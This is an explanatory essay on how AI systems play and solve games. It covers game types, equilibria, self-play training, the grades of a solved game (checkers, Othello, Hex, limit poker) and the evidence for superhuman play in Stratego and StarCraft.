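# When AI Systems Solve Games: Definitions, Compute and Forecasts

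## What kinds of games are these, and how do AI systems learn to play them?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games as test problems since the early 1950s. Christopher Strachey wrote a checkers program for the Ferranti Mark 1 computer in 1951. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that, before the match, most experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In 2025 the program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces, against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*).

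Games are useful for testing AI systems because the rules define exactly what can happen, every game ends in a result, and a system's skill can be measured against that of human players. For the same reasons, people use the dates of AI wins at games to track progress and try to predict the next win. This only works if the wins are comparable. Chess and Diplomacy, for example, are both board games, but playing them well may require quite different methods.

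### Four ways in which games differ

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, every player sees the whole position and the whole history of moves. In a game of imperfect information, some players know things about the state of the game that others do not. Whether a game involves chance is a separate question. Backgammon uses dice but hides nothing from the players, so researchers usually count it as a perfect-information game.

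Games also differ in the number of players and in how the players' interests relate. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library of games for AI research, defines three types. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every possible ending, so one side's gain is the other's loss. It is a game of identical interest if all players receive the same payoff at every ending. Games with neither constraint are general-sum and can mix conflict with cooperation.

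Finally, games differ in whether players move in turn, all at once, or continuously in real time. A Go program that computes for five seconds uses only time on its own clock, but in a real-time strategy game the opponent's army keeps moving while the program computes.

| Game | Players | What is hidden | Interests | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | nothing | opposed | in turn |
| Go | 2 | nothing | opposed | in turn |
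| Texas hold'em poker | 2 or more | opponents' cards | opposed | in turn |
| Stratego | 2 | types of the opponent's pieces | opposed | in turn |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | a player's own cards | shared | in turn |
| Dou dizhu | 3 | other players' cards | one "landlord" against two allied "peasants" | in turn |
| Diplomacy | 7 | the orders others are writing | mixed | all at once |
| StarCraft II | usually 2 | parts of the map out of sight | opposed, with two players | real time |

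Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outward, so only their teammates can see them. Dou dizhu, one of the most popular card games in China, has three players but only two sides.

Diplomacy is a contest for territory on a map of Europe. All the pieces are visible and there are no dice, but it isn't a game of perfect information because players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Each player must therefore guess what the others are about to do. The game is also designed so that nobody can win without allies, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which studies the variant in which players may not talk.

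Plaat lists both poker and StarCraft as non-zero-sum, while Lanctot and colleagues class small versions of poker as zero-sum. Zero-sum fits better when poker is played for chips, at least if the house takes no fee, because every chip one player wins is a chip another player loses. This is still true with three players, but two of them can then do well together at the expense of the third, which may be what Plaat has in mind when he mentions collaboration at the poker table.

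### Strategy, information set and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

In rock-paper-scissors, the two players normally show their hands at the same moment. Lanctot and colleagues point out that an equivalent game has turns. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the second player does the same, and then both turn over their papers. When the second player writes, the game could be in any of three situations, because the first player may have written rock, paper or scissors. The second player cannot tell these situations apart, so has to act the same way in all three. Together they form an information set, which is the set of all situations that a player cannot distinguish, given what that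 player has seen. Simultaneous moves count as hidden information because they are equivalent to turns in which the second player cannot see the first player's choice.

A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, is a complete rule for play. It assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each option with probability one third".

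A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability 1/3. If one player does this, the other player's rock earns 0 against rock, −1 against paper and +1 against scissors, which averages to 0. Paper and scissors also average 0, as does any mixture of the three, so neither player can gain by switching. If one player instead chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always played paper would earn an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ point per game.

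In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result over many games, whatever the opponent does. It does not always win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages zero even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every time. The guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two players or when the players' interests are not opposed. Such games may have several equilibria, and a player who follows one while the others follow another can do badly.

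The same arithmetic applies to bluffing in poker. In a toy version with two players and three cards (jack, queen and king), each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either may then bet one more chip. Suppose the first player holds the queen, declines to bet, and faces a bet from the second player, who must have either the king or the jack. If the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three, then one bet in four is a bluff. From that point on, calling wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, so it averages zero, the same as folding. Bluffing more often would make calling profitable, while bluffing less often would let the first player safely fold every queen, so the second player would win less with the king. Good play in games like this therefore requires choosing at random, in the right proportions.

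### How a system learns to play

For decades the strongest chess programs combined a search that looked ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that scored the positions the search reached. Human experts helped tune the evaluation function. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, replaced the expert knowledge with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (parameters). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its design, and many later systems follow it.

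The network, called a policy-value network, takes a position as input and produces two outputs: the policy, which is a probability for every possible move, and the value, which is a single number that estimates the result of the game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compares the move probabilities to a "first glance" at the board, which a search then refines.

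Self-play trains the network on games against itself or its earlier versions. In AlphaGo Zero the parameters start at random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The current network plays both sides of a game. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulated continuations. Each simulation follows moves that have a good average value so far, a high probability from the network, or few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there.
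2. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.
3. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the value output comes closer to the actual result, and the move probabilities come closer to the proportions that the search produced.

The last step minimises a quantity whose two main parts are (*z* − *v*)² and −Σ *π* log *p*, where *z* is the result, *v* the predicted value, *π* the search's proportions and *p* the network's probabilities. The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by learning from the search, and the improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated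 Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general form of the method applied to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

Self-play is harder when information is hidden. For example, a program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training only to beat its latest version will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without ever settling on playing each move a third of the time. Fictitious play, an older remedy, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Sokota and colleagues instead made the updates smaller, adjusting the size of each change along with a penalty that keeps the strategy close to random play early in training.

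Even with better training against copies of itself, a system that has never played anyone else may be badly prepared for other players. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the example of DORA, a program trained without human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly with agents other than itself in the full seven-player game.

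After training, a system can simply play the move to which its network assigns the highest probability. It can also look ahead during the game, which is called test-time search. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. After 40 days of training, the network alone rated 3,055, just below AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the same network rated 5,185, well above every other program in the comparison. This 2,130-point gain reflects only the search during play; AlphaGo Zero had also used search throughout its training.

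Test-time search needs a starting position, but in a game like Stratego the player does not know the full position. Ataraxos therefore uses an additional belief network to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are, and it looks ahead from many sampled guesses about those pieces.

### Units of computation

Training time is a poor measure of the computation used. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, but in that time 5,000 of Google's specialised processors (TPUs) were generating its games. Generating the games took 20,000 processor-hours, not counting the 64 newer processors that trained the network.

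A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training neural networks. For example, Ataraxos's self-play training used 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for one week, or 16 × 168 = 2,688 GPU-hours. Its belief network used four H100s for four days, or 4 × 96 = 384 GPU-hours. The total is 3,072 GPU-hours.

A 2025 processor does far more computation in an hour than a 2015 one, so comparisons across years need a unit that does not depend on the chip. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total FLOP performed during training. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Chips rarely run at their advertised speed, so a conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP is an estimate unless somebody measured the operations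 directly. Training compute does not include the computation used during play, which recurs with every game.

### Solved, superhuman, strong

Reports about AI and games tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Calling a game solved is a mathematical claim about the game itself. In checkers, the standard example, researchers worked through all the relevant lines of play and proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A system is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players under stated conditions, which is an empirical claim. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, which was already beyond human level, but nobody has proved that perfect play in chess ends in a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote only that the optimal result "is believed" to be a draw.

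Calling a system strong is a weaker claim, and it means little until the reader knows what the system was compared with. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, reported a program that ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games on a popular website, which is a high standard but not a superhuman one. In the Ataraxos paper, Sokota and colleagues claim a superhuman result for Stratego, based on matches against a champion, but claim the "state of the art" for Hanabi and dou dizhu, which means that their programs did better than earlier programs.

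Calling a game "solved" does not imply that the other claims hold. For example, a strategy that provably never loses at checkers may repeatedly draw with a mediocre player whom a human champion would beat.

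## When does a game count as solved?

People usually call a game solved when somebody has established its game-theoretic value, which is the result when every player plays perfectly. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that "solved" could mean at least three different things, even for two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. All three concern the game-theoretic value.

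| Grade | What researchers must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | the value of the starting position | Hex on large boards |
| Weakly solved | a strategy, for each side, that secures this value from the start | Checkers |
| Strongly solved | a strategy that secures the value of every legal position | Awari |

A strongly solved game is also weakly solved. A weakly solved game is also ultra-weakly solved, because if the solving program plays one game against itself, the result must be the game's value.

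For the weak and strong grades, Allis also required that the strategy run on "reasonable resources". He had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move, but conceded that the exact amount is open to discussion. Without such a limit, chess would already count as weakly solved, because a program with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every possible line to its end.

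### Hex: a known winner without a known strategy

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. John Nash proved that the first player wins with perfect play on every *n* × *n* board. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, date the proof to 1949, while Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, dates it to 1952. The argument is called strategy-stealing:

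1. Hex cannot end in a draw. The only way to block every path between the opponent's sides is to build a connected wall, and that wall joins the blocker's own sides.
2. The game is finite and hides nothing, so without draws one of the two players must have a winning strategy.
3. Suppose that the second player has it.
4. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and use the second player's strategy from that point on, as though the opponent had moved first. The board is symmetrical, so the strategy works for either side. If it ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player places a stone in any other cell and ignores that one instead.
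5. An extra stone can never hurt its owner in Hex, so the first player would win.
6. Both players cannot win the same game, so the supposition in step 3 is false. The first player has the winning strategy.

The argument does not identify any winning move, because the strategy it "steals" does not exist. Researchers have had to find winning strategies by computer search, one board size at a time. Müller lists results for every opening move on boards up to 9×9, and for an opening in the centre on 10×10.

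### Checkers: working from both ends

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game towards the middle.

For the end of the game, the team used retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from finished positions. A position with only one piece on the board is a win for whoever owns the piece. Play from a two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position, whose value is already known, or to a repetition, which is a draw. The team used the two-piece values to work out the three-piece values, and continued in this way up to ten pieces. This gave the exact values of 39 trillion positions, which they compressed into 237 gigabytes. The eight-piece part took from 1989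 to 1996 to compute, but only a month when it was repeated in 2001.

A forward search then looked for lines of play from the start that reached this database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so many lines get down to ten pieces early. A manager program stored the proof so far and chose which positions to examine next. Other programs, running on about 50 computers, tried to find the values of those positions. They first ran Chinook, the team's world-class checkers player, for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, they spent 100 seconds on a search designed for proofs. At first the manager treated any sufficiently lopsided estimate from Chinook as a win or a loss, so that it could complete an outline of the proof. It then repeated the process with stricter thresholds until only proven results remained.

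Most positions did not need a value. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible opening moves. For one of them, the team showed that Black can get at least a draw against all seven White replies, and that one of those replies holds Black to a draw. For each of the other six, the team only had to find one White reply that prevents a Black win. In total, the team needed results for only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. The stored proof contains around 10 million positions, each of which took a search of around 10 million more, so the forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions.

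A computation that runs for years on many machines can go wrong through programming bugs or corrupted data. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and other researchers verified some of the computations independently. The team also compared the main lines with published human analysis and found small errors only in the human analysis. They argued that one wrong value 40 moves from the start would be extremely unlikely to affect the final answer, since it would have to change the outcome at every step back to the start.

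This is a weak solution because, if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not contain the winning reply. A strong solution would need values for all 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team estimated that these would fill about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression.

### Awari: an answer for every position

Awari, a game of sowing and capturing 48 stones, is small enough for retrograde analysis to cover completely. Müller reports that in 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal used 144 processors to compute the value and best move for all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions. Their computation showed that the starting position is a draw.

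A program with a strong solution to a game can still fail to beat weak players. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, note that a program with the full solution of that game draws many games against novices. It wins whenever the opponent makes a losing mistake, but it treats all drawn positions as equal, so it doesn't steer the opponent towards positions where a mistake is likely. They therefore computed a finer ranking of the draws, and use the term "ultra-strongly solved" for a strategy that improves the chances of beating a fallible player.

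### The claimed solution of Othello

Othello on the standard 8×8 board has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution and finds that the game is a draw, as expert players had long expected. His proof has three stages:

1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which a player can move, counting mirror images and rotations once. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each.
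2. He selected 2,587 of these positions so that, if the predictions for all of them were correct, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. He broke these down into positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax could search to the end of the game. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, the procedure added more positions, until the proof no longer relied on any estimates.

The last stage required exact results for about 1.5 billion positions, and Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to get them. At the speed Takizawa reports, this search would take a single 3 GHz processor core around 1,300 years.

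Takizawa says his result only just qualifies as a weak solution. His program looks up its moves until 36 empty squares remain and then uses Edax, which still needs a lot of computation for some positions. The program never loses, but he doesn't guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder.

When Yamana (山名, 2024) wrote *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* for the Information Processing Society of Japan, he warned that the proof had not been peer reviewed or replicated. In the TalkChess forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023), John Kominek worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might let it skip relevant moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the changes affect only the preliminary, shallower searches and that the final search is still exact. He had also tested the original program's endgame solver on thousands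 of positions.

Delorme's inspection resolves the most specific doubt about the method, but he did not recompute the 1.5 billion results. Takizawa argues that hardware faults are unlikely because most of the work ran on error-correcting memory, and he has published his code and data so others can repeat any part of the computation. Nobody appears to have published a full independent rerun. The result is probably correct, but it has had less outside verification than the checkers proof.

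In the same paper, Takizawa suggested a grade between weak and strong, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines it precisely. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise if at least one player plays perfectly, whatever the other does. It gives the right reply to any blunder but leaves out positions that arise only after both sides have made mistakes, which saves a great deal of work. For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution is about 9,000 times smaller than a published strong one. Takizawa also found a semi-strong solution for 6×6 Othello, but his attempt at a strong one ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions.

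### Solutions from 2025 and 2026

Recent solutions mostly concern small games or small boards. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a two-player game that starts from a random deal. The solver solved all 15,765,750 deals in 92 minutes on 20 processor cores and can find a perfect move in under a millisecond, so there is little reason to store the answers. Marrow (2025), in *The 3×3 Solution to the Game of Tak*, completed an earlier proof by Joshua Achiam that the first player can force a win on the smallest board. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) extends strong solving to the one-player sliding-tile puzzle 2048, on a board slightly smaller than the usual 4×4.

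In Go, proof lags far behind playing strength. Programs have beaten the best humans on the full 19×19 board since 2016, but the largest board in Müller's 2023 list of solved boards is 5×6, and he named 6×6 as a challenge for the near future. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds new board values under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier position.

Researchers still use Allis's grades to separate proof from other evidence. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests hand-constructed neural networks on games of increasing difficulty. Six small games and two chess endgames in the set are strongly solved, so the networks' moves can be compared with the right answer in every position. Two full-size games are not solved in any sense, so the evidence for those is only statistical.

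### Why hidden information breaks the grades

Allis's definitions assume that every position has a value of its own. This isn't true in games with hidden information, where a position's value can depend on how the opponent plays.

A table with one value per position cannot describe the three-card poker game from the previous section, because the value of a position depends on how the opponent plays. When the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling wins three chips against the jack and loses one against the king. If *p* is the probability that the bettor holds the jack, calling is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 chips on average. Against an opponent who never bluffs, *p* is 0 and calling loses a chip. If the opponent bets every jack, *p* is 1/2 and calling gains a chip on average, even though the cards and bets are the same.

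A list of best moves also fails, because good play has to be random. If the list gave rock as the best move in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knew the list would win every round by playing paper.

As Müller notes, all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, which is the average result if two perfect players play very many games. An equilibrium strategy secures that average from the start of the game, so it is a natural counterpart to a weak solution for games with chance or hidden information. Heule and Rothkrantz conclude that researchers cannot compute a game-theoretic value for games where chance or hidden information matters, which is too strong for two-player zero-sum games.

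The counterpart to a strong solution is less clear, because an equilibrium may allow poor play in situations that only arise after a player has made a mistake. An exact equilibrium is also hard to compute in a large game, because it consists of an enormous number of probabilities, and the usual algorithms get closer to the right values without reaching them exactly. A useful definition therefore has to include a measure of how close a strategy is to an equilibrium.

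### Exploitability

The standard measure is exploitability: how much a perfect opponent could win against a fixed strategy, beyond the value of the game. For a strategy *σ* it is

*ε*(*σ*) = *v* − min*τ* *u*(*σ*, *τ*)

Here *u*(*σ*, *τ*) is the average payoff to a player who uses *σ* against an opponent who uses *τ*, the minimum is taken over all the opponent's strategies, and *v* is the value of the game to that player. The result is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. The perfect opponent knows every probability in the player's strategy, but not the player's hidden cards or next random choice.

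The rock-paper-scissors player from the previous section, who plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time, loses an average of 0.25 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent would do worse by always playing rock, which earns ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0, or scissors, which earns ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25.

No mixture of rock, paper and scissors can do better than the best of the three, so a perfect opponent always plays paper. The player then averages −0.25 points per round. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points per round. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1 point per round.

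### Heads-up limit hold'em

In 2015 this measure made it possible to claim a solution for a form of poker that people actually play. Heads-up limit hold'em is Texas hold'em for two players with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch, Johanson and colleagues, 2015) describes the solution and the resulting program, Cepheus.

The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The team used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program repeatedly plays a game against itself and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. According to Müller, the team divided the game into 110,565 parts and ran 1,579 iterations, using 200 computers with 24 cores each for 68.5 days and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. The computation therefore took 4,800 × 68.5 ≈ 329,000 core-days, or about 900 core-years.

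The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which means a perfect opponent would gain about one big blind every thousand hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. The figure is an average over both seats, because the dealer has an advantage.

Because the exploitability was not zero, Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved". They defined the term by considering someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy without mistakes for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. This person would play 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61 million hands. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result per hand over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

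The team asked whether such a lifetime would be enough to distinguish the strategy from a perfect one at 95% confidence. In a normal distribution, a result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below the average one time in 20. The threshold is therefore 1.64 × 0.00064 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand. A strategy with an exploitability below this threshold has at least a 1-in-20 chance of not losing money over the lifetime, even against a perfect opponent. Cepheus meets this standard, with an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per hand.

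By comparison, the rock-paper-scissors player with an exploitability of 0.25 would fail a test of this kind after about 30 rounds.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

One objection is that the choice of 70 years and 95% confidence is not based on anything in poker. The choice matters because Cepheus passes only narrowly. Over 61 million hands, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would finish ahead in roughly 94 lifetimes out of 100. At 90% confidence, the threshold would drop to about 0.0008 big blinds per hand and Cepheus would fail. It would also fail against a computer opponent that played a billion hands, because its expected loss would then be much larger than the swings from luck.

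The threshold also depends on how much luck the game involves. If a typical hand moved the result by 20 big blinds instead of 5, a strategy could be four times as exploitable and still pass. "Essentially solved" therefore doesn't mean the same quality of play in every game.

Exploitability is a computed number, so anyone who dislikes the threshold for "essentially solved" can choose another and compare. The test also assumes a far better opponent than any human, since no human could know the right response at 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and more iterations would reduce the exploitability further. Allis's "reasonable resources" is a convention too, but in checkers it only limits how long a computer may take to produce a move, because the strategy itself contains no error. The poker threshold is a judgement about how much error to accept, so "essentially solved" is a useful label only when the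 exploitability figure is given with it.

### Looser uses of the word

People called checkers solved more than 40 years before the proof in 2007. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a game against a self-proclaimed master, and many accounts treated the win as a solution. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) distinguishes between solving a game publicly, practically and provably. Samuel's program had solved checkers only publicly. By 1996 another program, Chinook, had solved it practically by becoming the best player in the world, but there was still no proof.

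In machine learning, "solved" often means only that a program has passed a score threshold. For example, CartPole-v0, a task in the Gym collection that OpenAI released in 2016, requires a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. The task counted as solved once a program averaged at least 195 out of 200 points over 100 consecutive attempts. An average score like this describes typical results under the test conditions but guarantees nothing about the worst case. Cepheus also had to meet a threshold, but one that limited its loss against the best possible opponent.

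Researchers can test whether a trained program has solved a game in Allis's sense only if they have the game's exact values. Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on a tiny version of Chinese checkers with 320,320 positions, all of which an earlier solver had evaluated. They proposed measuring weak solving by playing the program against every possible sequence of replies and counting how often it achieved the game's value. To measure strong solving, they proposed checking the program's evaluation and chosen move in every position. Neither test is feasible for full-size chess or Go, because nobody has the exact values.

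## How is superhuman play shown without a proof?

Without exact values, the evidence that a program is superhuman has to come from matches against people. A match is only a sample of play, and it can mislead. The opponents may not be among the best in the world, or may have no reason to try hard. Luck may decide a short match, or the match may end before the human has found the program's weaknesses. Those weaknesses matter because a program with a fixed strategy will repeat a mistake as often as an opponent can provoke it. The program may also have more information than the human, or faster controls.

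The match that tested Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, avoided most of these problems. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), four professionals played in parallel from morning to evening for 20 days, with a $200,000 prize pool. Few research groups can afford this, so poker researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each hand.

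### Taking the luck out of poker results

The arithmetic from the Cepheus test also gives the minimum length of a match. Suppose a program's expected winnings at heads-up limit hold'em are 0.05 big blinds per hand. With the same standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand and the same 95% threshold, it would have to play at least (1.64 × 5 / 0.05)² ≈ 27,000 hands for its advantage to be distinguishable from luck.

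*AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method that reduces this number. It first corrects for the luck of the cards. In the three-card poker game from the first section, suppose we roughly estimate that being dealt the king is worth +½ chip, the queen 0 and the jack −½. If a player wins one chip with the king, AIVAT subtracts the king's ½ chip and records a win of ½. A loss of one chip with the jack becomes a loss of ½. The three cards are equally likely, so the corrections average to zero. Poor estimates make the method less effective, but they don't favour either side.

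AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the program's random choices, because the researchers know their probabilities, but it can't do this for the human's choices.

The method also averages over the hands the program might have held. This works because the human couldn't see the program's cards, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. The researchers work out the result for each possible hand and weight it by how likely the program was to hold that hand and play as it did. A single lucky showdown then has much less effect on the total.

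In the original tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the 27,000 hands in the example would fall to about 3,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar cut in standard deviation, 68%, over a million games of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself.

AIVAT can't make up for badly chosen opponents. If the humans are weak or careless, it only measures more precisely how the program does against them.

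### Two evaluations in Stratego

DeepMind tested its Stratego program, DeepNash, on the games website Gravon over two weeks in April 2022. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report that it won 42 of 50 ranked matches, or 84%. For the ratings, they left out two matches played by an earlier version and one that timed out because of a human error. DeepNash came third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Its 2022 rating was 1,799, behind players rated 1,868 and 1,831.

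The paper calls this human expert level, which is reasonable for third place. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), uses the stronger word "mastered".

Sokota and colleagues, who later built Ataraxos, raise four objections to the Gravon result:

- Most strong players had already left Gravon, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people.
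- The opponents didn't know that an official evaluation was under way, so they may not have played their best.
- They didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to try tactics that work against programs.
- They didn't know that its strategy was fixed, so they couldn't tell that a weakness from one game would still be there in the next.

Sokota and colleagues have an interest in making the earlier program, DeepNash, look weak, but a later result supports them. DeepNash played demonstration games against attendees at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. It won 19 and lost 9, a win rate of 68%, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer.

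A direct match between DeepNash and Ataraxos would have been better evidence. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for one, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Both programs did play the same five older Stratego bots. DeepNash won 97.9% to 100% of its games against each bot, and Ataraxos won 97% to 99%. Wins over weak programs are therefore almost useless for comparing strong ones, since DeepNash did slightly better against all five bots but Ataraxos has a much better record against champions.

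To evaluate Ataraxos, the team had it play 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, so that he could rest and prepare between games. They told him in advance that the program would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. That is almost the same percentage as DeepNash achieved on Gravon, but Ataraxos faced a much stronger and better-prepared opponent.

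To see whether luck could explain the result, suppose that the two sides were equally strong, so that each of the 16 decisive games was like the toss of a fair coin. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely sequences of 16 results. In one of them Ataraxos wins every game, and in 16 of them it loses exactly one. The probability of a result at least this good is therefore

(1 + 16) / 65,536 = 17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

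or about 1 in 3,900.

This calculation assumes that the games were independent, but Niemeijer was looking for weaknesses in a program that never changed, so what he learned in one game could affect how he played the next. The 16 games may therefore provide less evidence than 16 independent ones. Winning at least seven out of eight independent games, for example, would be far less convincing, since a player would do that against an equal opponent with probability 9/256, or about 0.035. However, only Niemeijer could adapt, so the dependence probably helped him more than it helped Ataraxos. The exact probability is unreliable, but luck is still a poor explanation for the 15–1 result.

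The series also involved only one opponent. Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against various players at the 2025 World Championship and won 38, but these were less formal.

The closer two players are in strength, the more games it takes to show which is better. In Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per side, Ataraxos first played Niemeijer without search and won by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would do at least this well about 28% of the time, so the series is weak evidence on its own. In a second 50-game series, Ataraxos used search and won by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. The same calculation for this series gives about 1%.

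### AlphaStar: speed and the view of the map

Equal access to the game is the hardest condition to agree on in real-time games. In December 2018, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a strong professional who appears to have finished 13th in that year's World Championship Series standings. If the two were equally strong, AlphaStar would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five games.

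Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, concluded that AlphaStar was broadly at a high professional level, but that the match did not show it was the stronger player in general. One problem was that StarCraft players give separate commands to many units, so a program that can give them faster than any human may win battles without having a better plan. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with humans when its command speed is limited.

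Critics also objected to AlphaStar's view of the map. A human has to move a camera to see different areas, but this version of AlphaStar received information about every visible unit at once. In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to use a camera. That version had also trained for less time, so this one game doesn't show how much the wider view helped.

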